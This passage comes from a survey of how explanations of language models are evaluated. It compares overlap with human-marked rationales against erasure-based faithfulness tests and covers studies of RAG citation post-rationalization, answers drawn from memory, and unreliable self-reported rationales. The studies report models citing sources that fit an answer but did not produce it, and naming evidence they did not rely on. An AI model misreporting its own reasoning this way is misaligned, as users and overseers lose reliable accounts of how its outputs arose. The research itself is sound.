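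Comparing the models better separates the three readings. Averaged over each dataset, BERT was less confident on the marked words alone than on the full text, while ModernBERT was mostly more confident on the marked words. The texts and marks were the same for both models, so gaps in the annotation can't be the whole explanation. The models must use the surrounding text differently or react differently to losing it. Masking the other words instead of deleting them gave similar scores, but that doesn't rule out disruption, because both leave the model without normal sentences.

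Kamp and colleagues used HateXplain to test directly for incomplete annotation, comparing the words highlighted by at least one annotator with those highlighted by all of them. The larger set had better sufficiency for all four models, which suggests that the stricter marks left out words the models could use. But almost any larger set should do better, because it keeps more of the text. A fair test would add random words to the stricter marks until both sets were the same size.

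*Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) included a control of this sort. It gave a classifier passages from company disclosures along with the marked spans that contradicted each other. Accuracy was 0.653 with the right spans and 0.515 with random spans of the same length. A separate model given only the passages reached 0.619, so the random spans seem to have misled the classifier, which had been trained with relevant ones. The content of the marked spans therefore mattered, but the gap between 0.653 and 0.515 overstates how much they helped.

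### Memory as a cue

Annotators can mark only what is in the text, so their highlights can't show when a language model also uses what it learned in training. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) studied models that label texts for researchers. When a text contained only weak evidence about leadership, using an exact name instead of a neutral one shifted the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.298 in a held-out test. The shift for GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.152, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Swapping a name leaves the sentence intact, so disrupted text is unlikely to explain the shifts.

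Fact-checking can show how far memory lets a model cite the sentences people marked without relying on them. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models judge FEVER claims and cite the sentences they had used. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating the process for four rounds. They deleted the sentences the model cited rather than the ones people marked, but they also scored how well the two agreed.

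They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in two ways. Standard fine-tuning taught it to give the right verdict and cite the human-marked sentences. The other method also used copies of each document without those sentences, and taught the model to answer that these copies didn't contain enough information.

| Model | Overlap with human marks (F1) | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy kept after one deletion | Accuracy kept after four |
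|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.2 | 83.1 | 56% | 32% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 80.0 | 96.2 | 89% | 89% |
| Fine-tuning with deleted evidence | 80.5 | 94.3 | 1% | 0% |

The two fine-tuned models have nearly the same overlap score, but removing the cited sentences rarely changed one model's verdict and almost always changed the other's. Using overlap as a proxy for faithfulness would therefore have rated them about equally faithful.

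Disruption can't explain why the standard model's verdicts stayed the same. Incomplete annotation might explain some of it, since FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim rather than all of it. For the model without fine-tuning, the further decline between the first and fourth deletions suggests that some documents did contain more evidence. But if most of them had, the third model should have kept many more of its verdicts too. This argument isn't conclusive, because that model might have learned to recognize documents with a gap in them, much as the detector built by Hsia and colleagues did. Deng and colleagues attribute the standard model's behavior mainly to memory, which seems the most likely explanation for claims about well-known facts from Wikipedia.

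## Whether a correct citation is one the model used

Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned fact-checker usually cited the sentences that people had marked, yet it rarely changed its verdict when those sentences were removed. This could also happen in any system that answers questions using documents and cites those documents. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages that seem relevant and a language model writes an answer from them, adding numbered markers that link sentences to passages.

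A citation is *correct* if the source supports the sentence, and *faithful* if the source also influenced the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation of document *a* for statement *s*:

1. *a* is one of the documents that the system retrieved.
2. *a* supports *s*.
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

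In their example, somebody asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. It may have taken the answer from document 1. Or it may have learned the answer in training, and then cited document 1 because it fits. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization: citing a source that fits an answer but played no part in producing it. The answer, the marker and the document are the same in both cases, so a reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong with either. (If the model cites document 2 instead, the reader can see the mistake.)

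This definition of "faithful" is narrower than the usual one because it requires correctness. If a model misreads a passage, writes something false and cites that passage, the citation shows exactly where the sentence came from but fails the second condition. The third condition separates the two Berlin cases.

### Scoring correctness

People can score a citation's correctness by reading the sentence and the source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, published in 2021, used human annotators to do this for answers, summaries and text generated from tables. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe the test behind it, which a sentence *s* passes if a person would accept "According to the source, *s*."

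Human annotation is slow, so researchers often use an entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text implies another. It receives the cited passage and the sentence that cites it, and the citation counts as correct if the model judges that the passage implies the sentence. One weakness is that a sentence such as "This was also false" means little on its own.

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tried to keep the context. They had language models write cited explanations of why 100 political claims were true or false. They hid the citations of one passage and asked people which sentences should cite it. GPT-4's explanations scored highest, with an F1 of 0.74 between people's choices and the hidden citations. When given the same task, large language models agreed with people much more than entailment models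 did, probably because the language models received the whole explanation.

Xing and colleagues take a high F1 to mean that an explanation is "faithful to the source evidence". But their annotators saw only the claim, the verdict, the passages and the explanation, and didn't know how GPT-4 had produced it, so F1 here measures the evidence.

Worledge and colleagues use clearer terms. *Corroborative* attribution finds sources that support an output, and *contributive* attribution finds sources that helped cause it. Whether a source supports an output doesn't depend on the model, and neither do the spans that human coders mark. Worledge and colleagues apply "contributive" to training data, while *ContextCite* (2024) applies it to text in the prompt, which includes the passages a RAG system retrieves.

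### Planting words in a passage the model didn't cite

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by adding irrelevant text to a passage, reasoning that this shouldn't change a faithful citation as long as the answer stayed the same. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then copied a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. If the model cited the altered passage for that phrase, they counted it as post-rationalization.

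The words here are planted to attract a citation, and nobody knows where the original answer came from. By contrast, when researchers plant cues in a classifier's training data, they know the model's reason.

The counts come from the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025). The last column is calculated from these counts.

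| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage for it | Share of reappearances | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

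The abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". This figure comes from 476 cases in which the researchers altered a relevant, uncited passage and the old phrase reappeared in the new answer. In 273 of them, the model cited the altered passage. The researchers reasonably dropped cases where the phrase disappeared, because there was no new citation to compare with the old one, but this raised the figure from 39%. More importantly, the percentage doesn't measure how many of the model's citations were post-rationalized before the researchers altered anything.

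Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, and cited three on average. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the same two passages plus the one about Nixon. The third citation is bad, but this result doesn't suggest that the model failed to use the first two.

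Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered passages contained enough information to produce the answer. When they gave the model only the altered passage in the 273 cases above, it reproduced the phrase 57 times. When they gave it only the passages it had originally cited, it reproduced the phrase 111 times. They conclude that most of the altered passages didn't contain the claim. This seems right, although the check is noisy, since the model didn't reproduce the phrase in most cases even with the original sources.

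### One base model and three search agents

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three search agents that other teams had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Training had rewarded all three agents when their final answers matched a reference answer, and had also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. No part of the reward depended on citing the right passage. Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether learning to answer correctly had also taught the agents to cite faithfully.

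They took about 500 questions from each of four sets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. They turned off the agents' search and gave all four models the same five passages per question. Every sentence had to end with exactly one citation, and they discarded any answer that broke this rule. A model could therefore cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation, which makes this a stricter test than the one on Command R+.

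For each sentence, the researchers planted the four consecutive words with the most characters. In one case, the base model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave essentially the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

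Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier study lacked, which is to run the model on the same passages without the planted words:

*attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them*

In their main variant, the words go into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence. Removing them restores the original prompt exactly. The model always picks its most probable next token, so it gives the original answer again, and that answer didn't cite the passage. The control rate is therefore 0 by construction. These are the attributable rates, in percent:

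| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 (52 of 371 sentences) | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 (29 of 319) | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 (64 of 433) | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 (25 of 864) | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding correct answers didn't make the citations more robust. Only one of the twelve differences between an agent and the base model was statistically significant, and it was in the wrong direction. On RAGTruth, R-Search followed the planted words 3 percentage points more often than the base model did. The study had a good chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

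The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned in training to search again when they needed more information but couldn't do so here. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from somewhat different sets of questions. The result may not hold when the agents do their own searching.

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. On QAMPARI the rate is closer to one in eleven. Like the 57%, these figures count citations that moved when there was bait, not citations that were unfaithful to begin with.

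Even so, 14% is far below 57%. Counting all cases would lower the 57% to 39%, and the rule of one citation per sentence probably explains some of the remaining gap. The models, the prompts and the way of choosing words also differ, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

### What the control caught

In another variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. They first counted a case if the new answer cited that passage anywhere. By that count, the base model's rate was 79% to 90% across the four question sets, which looks like very strong evidence of post-rationalization.

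Without the planted words, the rate was 100% in every set because the researchers had selected passages that the original answer cited. On RAGTruth, for example, the model cited the passage in all 623 cases without the planted words and in 558 with them. The attributable rates were negative, from −10 to −21 percentage points, so the high raw rates came entirely from selecting cited passages.

Counting only citations attached to the sentence whose words had been planted gave attributable rates of 10.6% to 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for a similar variant doesn't have the fault of including other citations, because they also counted only those for the planted phrase.

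Adding four words to a passage should, if anything, make a model more likely to cite it, but in 10% to 21% of cases (the negative rates) the model stopped citing it. So small edits seem to disturb citations for reasons unrelated to matching words. The control in the main variant can't measure this effect because it restores the original prompt and so involves no edit. A better control would add four unrelated words to the uncited passage.

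A third variant, in which Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question, partly fills the gap, though it is a much bigger edit. Without planted words, the four models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. When it contained planted words, the base model cited it for 10.8% of sentences on NQ. Matching words clearly attract citations, though a relevant passage may also gain a few from ordinary instability.

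### Did the model use the original source?

When a citation moves to planted words, it shows that the model's choice of citation is sensitive to surface matches. To conclude that the model hadn't used the original source, we also have to assume that whatever picked the citation also produced the sentence. At least three accounts of the Heath Ledger case fit the result:

- The model knew the answer from training and looked for a passage with matching words.
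- The model got the answer from the Ledger article, then chose the citation separately by matching words.
- The model followed its instructions, which were to answer only from the passages, and cited one that now contained the words of its answer.

Only the first reading is post-rationalization in the original answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge the third reading and say they haven't checked a sample by hand to see how often it applies. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested their assumption that adding text to the prompt doesn't change what the model bases its answer on.

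Khan and Bhuyan go too far in arguing that if a citation moves, it "was never evidence of where the answer came from". In ordinary documents, the passage with the matching words will often be the one the model used, so a citation chosen by matching can still be a decent guide to the source. A citation that stays put doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage either, because a model could answer from memory and then carefully choose a passage that supports the answer.

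An experiment on a model's internal activations gives the second account some support. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured how the model's tendency to begin a citation changed. Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove that tendency, although the question was identical in both runs. The activations at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected.

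Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model cites by matching names between the question and the document, and that it may do this in parallel with answering. If so, when a citation moves, we learn about the citing process but not where the answer came from. They didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

### Changing the fact instead

A more direct test is to change the fact in the documents and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with numbers, mostly dates. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that gives the false value must have got it from the passages, while one that repeats the original value has probably relied on memory.

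Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model in the September study, kept the original value in 35 of 426 decided cases, or 8.2%. Across six models the rate ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. Most answers therefore depended on the passages, at least when the passages disagreed with what the model had learned. In 220 cases the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original value without any passages, and it still followed the altered passages in 191 of them. So a model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany may still take the answer from document 1.

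The test shows that the model used the passages but not which one, because Abbas and colleagues changed the value in all of them. The rate also depended on the size of the change. It fell to 4.6% when a date moved by only 2 to 5 years and rose to 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years, but rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable. In an earlier version of the test, the rate for the same model was 18.7%, but the researchers had forgotten to change the passages' titles, which could still contain the true date.

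The 8.2% and the 14.0% can't be compared directly because the questions and prompts were different. Neither team ran both tests on the same sentences, which would show whether citations move more often when the answer came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models did no better than chance at picking out the answers from memory. They argue that this is because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain their result. None of the 35 memory-based answers cited a passage that still contained the original value, so those citations were incorrect, and a good check of correctness should have caught them. The experiment mostly shows that entailment models are bad at noticing a changed date. The Berlin example supports the argument without an experiment, because both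 citations are correct and even a perfect check would pass both.

### When correctness is enough

Someone who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, like a coder checking a suggested code, needs only a correct citation to a source she trusts. A reliable document that states a fact confirms it, although Abbas and colleagues say that a post-rationalized citation points to "evidence lacking confirmatory power".

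Their complaint has more force when the sources conflict. Suppose four of five retrieved trials found that a drug doesn't work, and a model that had learned that it does work cites only the fifth. The citation may be correct for the sentence it follows, but the reader gets a distorted picture of the evidence. She can correct that picture by reading the other four trials, without knowing anything about the model.

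Faithfulness matters when people want to draw conclusions about the system. Worledge and colleagues mention debugging a model and paying authors whose work contributed to an output. Finding sources that support the output isn't enough for either purpose.

Suppose a hospital's system answers questions about doses and cites the hospital's guideline. Staff check the citations for months and find them all correct. Then the guideline changes. If the system was using the guideline, its answers will change too, but if it was answering from memory, it may keep giving the old dose while citing the new guideline. The hospital can't tell from the correct citations which will happen. It could find out beforehand by changing a dose in a test copy of the guideline and asking the question again.

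## How the choice of measure changes which method wins

A hospital choosing an attribution method to produce highlights from its classifier will probably start with published comparisons. The winner often depends on whether the researchers checked the highlights against people's marks or against the model. The ERASER benchmark illustrates this well because DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and explained it in three ways, so the predictions stayed the same and only the token scores differed.

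Two of the methods use attention weights and gradients. The third, LIME, needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of a text with random words missing, records the classifier's probability for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

*probability ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ*

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if word *i* is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing. The fitted weight *wᵢ* becomes the word's score. The classifier that relied on "lisinopril" gave I10 a probability of 0.94 on the full note, 0.93 without "HTN" and 0.12 without "lisinopril". If it gives 0.11 without either word, the formula fits all four probabilities exactly with *b* = 0.11, a weight of 0.01 for "HTN" and 0.82 for "lisinopril".

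The table shows the three methods' scores on AUPRC and average comprehensiveness, where higher is better. AUPRC is higher when a method ranks human-marked tokens above the rest, and average comprehensiveness is higher when it ranks first the tokens whose removal lowers the model's confidence.

| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: gradient | AUPRC: LIME | Compr.: attention | Compr.: gradient | Compr.: LIME |
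|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
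| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

On the movie reviews, the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. Attention is first by AUPRC and last by comprehensiveness, and LIME is the reverse. Attention has the worst comprehensiveness on all seven datasets but the best AUPRC on five of them. On the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME is best on both measures.

Some of the five reversals are weak. The texts in BoolQ and Evidence Inference were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of network. It barely learned the tasks (its F1 was 0.471 and 0.429), and its comprehensiveness scores are all close to zero. On CoS-E, attention hardly beat random scores on AUPRC. The movie reviews and MultiRC are the most convincing cases.

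LIME may also have an unfair advantage on comprehensiveness because it works by removing words, as the test does. Ju and colleagues objected to this circularity. Planted cues provide a check that doesn't depend on removal in the same way. When Bastings and colleagues planted made-up words in film reviews and used BERT as the classifier, the plain gradient beat LIME at finding those words for both two-word rules. Their classifiers differed from those in ERASER, but for film reviews each of the three kinds of measure has favored a different method.

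It is hard to predict where the measures will agree, so finding out requires running both tests. Text length doesn't explain it, because FEVER and MultiRC texts are both about 300 tokens long, yet the measures agree on one and disagree on the other. Classifier accuracy doesn't explain it either, because the classifiers for movie reviews and e-SNLI were both at least 96% accurate.

### Asking the model which words mattered

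Researchers can also ask a language model to list the words it based its answer on. This takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals, but the reply may not match how the model reached the answer.

One team compared such replies with attribution methods on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, three small open models. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and a set of short biographies of medical workers, all with human-marked words. To measure faithfulness, they masked the chosen words and counted how often the predicted label changed, always masking the same number of words for each method. Here are the percentages of e-SNLI labels that changed, after the team had fine-tuned the models on the task:

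| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Highest attention weights | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Highest gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Highest gradient times input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Human-marked words | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking the words the model had named changed fewer labels than masking random words. The best attribution method beat the models' own answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset. After fine-tuning, the attribution methods also generally agreed better with the human marks, so they did better on both kinds of measure.

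The row for human-marked words is surprising because masking those words changed at least as many labels as masking the words chosen by any method, even though the annotators had never seen these models. The pattern held for most of the other combinations, with one exception for Mistral on the biographies. Apparently the fine-tuned models had learned to use the words that people mark. Overlap with the marks would be a reasonable guide to faithfulness for such a model, but only the masking test could show that.

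Before fine-tuning, the same test was useless on e-SNLI for Mistral and Llama 2, because masking every word in the input never changed their labels. Llama 2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs regardless of content, so even a perfect explanation would have scored close to zero. On FEVER, Llama 3 changed its verdict in 12.7% of cases when random words were missing but in only 1.3% when all of them were, so these rates make no sense as a measure of how much it relied on the text. The team suggests that inconclusive results in earlier studies may come from models that were bad at the task.

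Fine-tuning could also change which method won. On the biographies, masking the words Llama 3 named changed 36.9% of its labels before fine-tuning, against 28.8% for the best attribution method. After fine-tuning, the figures were 16.1% and 18.8%, so the attribution method did better. A hospital that fine-tunes a model would therefore be wrong to rely on results from the original version.

### Explaining in English

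*Lost in Interpretation*, from May 2026, reports an even sharper disagreement between measures. It tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, machine-translated from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain. The models had to give a label, copy out the words they had used as evidence, and write a short explanation. The conditions differed only in whether the model wrote the explanation in the input's language or in English. The copied evidence was always in the input's language, so the same tests applied to both conditions.

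The study defines comprehensiveness as the share of labels that change when the cited words are masked, and sufficiency as the share that stay the same when only the cited words remain. Higher is therefore better for both. With two models, four languages and three tasks, there were 24 comparisons:

- By overlap with the human rationales, asking for English did better in 16 of the 24.
- By comprehensiveness, it did worse in all 24.
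- By sufficiency, it did better in all 24.

For Hindi fact-checking with Qwen, for example, English explanations scored better on two of the three measures: overlap rose from 0.197 to 0.243 and sufficiency from 0.334 to 0.612, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.579 to 0.101. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.741 to 0.735.

The authors interpret the pattern as a shift towards evidence that reads like a tidy summary but isn't what the model needed. That is possible. A change in how much text the models quoted wouldn't easily produce the pattern, because both erasure scores should rise with quote length.

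Another possible explanation is that the instruction to write in English makes a model's label harder to change, whatever is masked. Fewer labels would then change when the cited words are masked, which would lower comprehensiveness, and fewer would change when all the other words are masked, which would raise sufficiency. All 24 comparisons fit this pattern. Masking random words in both conditions would help to tell the two explanations apart, but the main results have no such baseline.

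One of the study's examples is also less clear than it looks. The Hindi premise is that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. When Qwen explained its label in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed the label. When it explained the label in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that changed nothing. The study presents the English explanation as a case of high agreement with people but low reliance, though agreement was lower in English (0.50) than in Hindi (0.67). And if either phrase alone was enough for the label, masking both could change it when masking one would not, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

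### Scoring systems on what they were taught

The comparisons so far mostly keep the model fixed. Many others compare two systems that differ in both the model and the explanation, and often one of the two was trained on the same human-marked spans used for scoring.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a fact-checker for FEVER that makes the effect easy to see. It splits a document into sentences and judges the claim against each one separately. Then it picks the sentence where it is most confident and takes its verdict from that sentence alone. During training, it minimizes a weighted sum of its errors:

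*loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ*

where *ℓᵢ* is the error when judging from sentence *i*, and *wᵢ* is larger for sentences where the model is more confident. The weights add up to 1, so the model does best by being confident about sentences that lead it to the right verdict. It doesn't need anybody to mark the evidence. The researchers also trained a second version that did learn from the marked sentences.

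| Version | Verdict accuracy | Sentence F1 against human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts only | 90.1 | 79.7 |
| Trained on verdicts and marked sentences | 90.7 | 91.9 |

Each version highlights the sentence it took its verdict from, so at the level of whole sentences both are equally faithful, even though the second looks much better at explaining itself. The extra training changed which sentences the model uses without making the highlights a more accurate account of how it reaches its verdicts. The training may well have produced a better fact-checker, and the second version did slightly better on a test where the wording of the claim gives no hint of the answer (an F1 of 67.8 against 65.1).

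Glockner and colleagues consider the lower-scoring kind of highlight more trustworthy as an explanation, because the model selected it only for its usefulness. Part of the gap may come from incomplete annotation in FEVER.

Their results on MultiRC show more directly how training on marks can teach a model to point at text it doesn't need. Without training on the marks, the best model chose a marked sentence in 79.4% of cases where it correctly called a proposed answer true, but in only 36.2% of cases where it correctly called one false. Rejecting answers because it finds no support for them would produce this pattern. An ordinary BERT model behaved similarly. After the researchers deleted all the marked sentences, it still recognized 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones.

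Training on the human marks raised the 36.2% figure to 80.3% but did not improve the models' best accuracy. The model had learned to choose the sentence an annotator would choose, in cases where it could reject the answer without that sentence.

Whether training on human rationales improves the score can depend on the overlap formula. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' select-then-predict system with and without human rationales. On e-SNLI, the version trained with rationales had a much higher token F1 (0.692 against 0.379). On movie reviews, it scored higher on IOU F1 (0.124 against 0.012) but lower on token F1 (0.285 against 0.322).

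### The same problem in medical coding

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) wanted to match the explanations of a supervised medical coding model without paying coders to mark evidence. The supervised model is trained on 181 marked documents in MDACE, with the kind of penalty that Cheng and colleagues used to pull attention weights towards the coders' marks. Those weights then serve as the model's highlights, so scoring the highlights for overlap with coders' marks measures almost exactly what the model was trained to do.

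The researchers' alternative changes two things. First, they train the coding model to depend on fewer irrelevant words. One way is to add a penalty for being too sensitive to its input:

*loss = coding error + λ × size of the gradient of the coding error*

Second, they replace attention with a new method, AttInGrad, which multiplies two scores for each token:

*score = attention weight × size of (gradient times input)*

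AttInGrad is based on the observation that attention and gradient scores often make mistakes, but rarely the same ones. Multiplying the two scores lowers the ranking of tokens that only one method rates highly. Suppose "HTN" has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.02, and "lisinopril" has 0.20 and 0.40. Attention alone puts "HTN" first, but the products are 0.006 and 0.08, so AttInGrad puts "lisinopril" first. For the classifier that relied on the drug, this ranking would be more faithful, but it would score lower on overlap with the human-marked spans.

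Edin and colleagues report that the combination produced explanations at least as plausible and faithful as the supervised model's, with no marked evidence in training. That is useful to hospitals that can't afford annotation, especially because each new version of a coding system would otherwise need its own marked spans.

The plausibility half of that result is easy to interpret because the coders' marks are the same for every model. The faithfulness half is harder to interpret because average erasure scores aren't comparable across models. Edin and colleagues themselves criticize two earlier studies for making that comparison. Comparing AttInGrad with attention on a single model avoids the problem.

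The choice of human annotations can also change which method wins. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) had medical professionals annotate 150 hospital records. The annotators marked an average of 35.9 spans per document, compared with 14.1 in MDACE, and their spans averaged 5.4 tokens, compared with 2.1. They also marked indirect signs of a condition, including medications. A method that highlights "lisinopril" for high blood pressure could therefore gain points on the new dataset and lose them on MDACE for the same highlight.

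Li and colleagues compared highlights from three sources: a dataset that links medical terms to codes, language models prompted to find the text supporting a given code, and the attention weights of trained coding models. The language models' highlights agreed well with the human marks. But Gemini 2 Flash, the best of those models, had no information about how the coding models worked, so its highlights don't explain their output. Only the attention highlights are an attempt to describe a model, and Li and colleagues sensibly ran faithfulness tests on those alone. Ranking all three sources together as explanations would be misleading, because the other two are only ways of finding evidence.

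They also found that showing the language model a few annotated examples from their dataset raised its agreement with the marks. Here too, the score rose because the model had learned what the annotators tend to mark. This probably helps coders, who want highlights in a familiar style.

### Which predictions count, and how many words

Some studies score only the cases where the model was right. This is hard to avoid when methods are scored against human marks, but it leaves out how well a method explains mistakes. For example, suppose a classifier assigns 1,000 codes, 900 of them correctly. One method finds the word the classifier relied on for 95% of the correct codes and 10% of the wrong ones. Another finds it for 90% of the correct codes and 80% of the wrong ones. The first method scores higher on the correct codes alone, but the second scores higher over all the codes, 89% to 86.5%, and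 is far more useful to someone looking for the cause of a mistake.

A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can score badly against human marks, because the marks show evidence for the correct label. Glockner and colleagues print part of a movie review that praises the acting for several sentences and then says the film fails. The marked evidence for its negative label is in the last sentence. If a classifier wrongly calls the review positive, a faithful highlight would probably fall on the praise and so score zero.

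An erasure test can fail in the same way if it measures task performance. Li and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the fall in coding performance, such as precision, when the rationale is removed. But if a drug name led the classifier to assign a wrong code, deleting the name may remove the error and raise precision. A correct explanation of the mistake would then lower the method's score. The original definition avoids this by tracking the probability of whatever label the model predicted.

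The number of highlighted words also affects which method wins. Researchers often choose a cut-off that matches how much people mark, which favors methods and models that use about as much text as people do. Suppose coders mark four tokens per note on average, and a note contains "essential hypertension (HTN)" and "lisinopril". The classifier relies only on "lisinopril". Method A ranks "lisinopril" first, followed by three irrelevant words. Method B ranks "essential", "hypertension" and "HTN" first and "lisinopril" fourth.

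| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top four tokens | 0.82 | about 0.82 |
| Comprehensiveness, top token only | 0.82 | about 0.01 |
| Token F1 against "essential hypertension HTN", top four tokens | 0.00 | 0.86 |

The difference in faithfulness between the two methods appears only with a highlight shorter than the human length. At the human length, they look equally faithful and B looks far more plausible, so B seems the obvious choice. Averaging over several lengths, as DeYoung and colleagues do, would reveal the difference if one of the lengths is short enough.

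### What a low overlap score could mean

A highlight's overlap with human marks depends both on what the model relied on and on whether the highlight shows it. Suppose two systems highlight "lisinopril" for I10 where the coder marked "HTN", so both score zero. The first classifier relied on "HTN", as a coder would hope, and only the highlight is wrong. The second relied on the drug, so its highlight is a good explanation, but the classifier might fail on patients who take lisinopril for heart failure. The hospital should replace the attribution method in the first case and the classifier in the second, but it can't tell from the score which case it has.

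Comparisons of attribution methods usually treat low overlap as the method's fault. *Explanation Alignment* instead proposes using overlap to score the model on how often it decides for the right reasons. The paper applied this score to nearly 200 image classifiers and found that it could identify those with spurious correlations, as well as differences between nearly identical models. This is a sensible use of overlap if the attribution method can be trusted, but something other than overlap has to establish that.

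If every method explains the same model, any difference in overlap with the human-marked spans must come from the methods, but the method with less overlap may still be the one that explains the model correctly.

Low overlap can also result from a difference in length alone. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Qwen checked an Arabic claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt and cited the two words that mean "its capital is Cairo". Masking those words changed its verdict, but their overlap with the human rationale was only 0.33 because the rationale also included the preceding sentence, which says that Egypt is a country in North Africa.

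### Why averaging the two scores doesn't help

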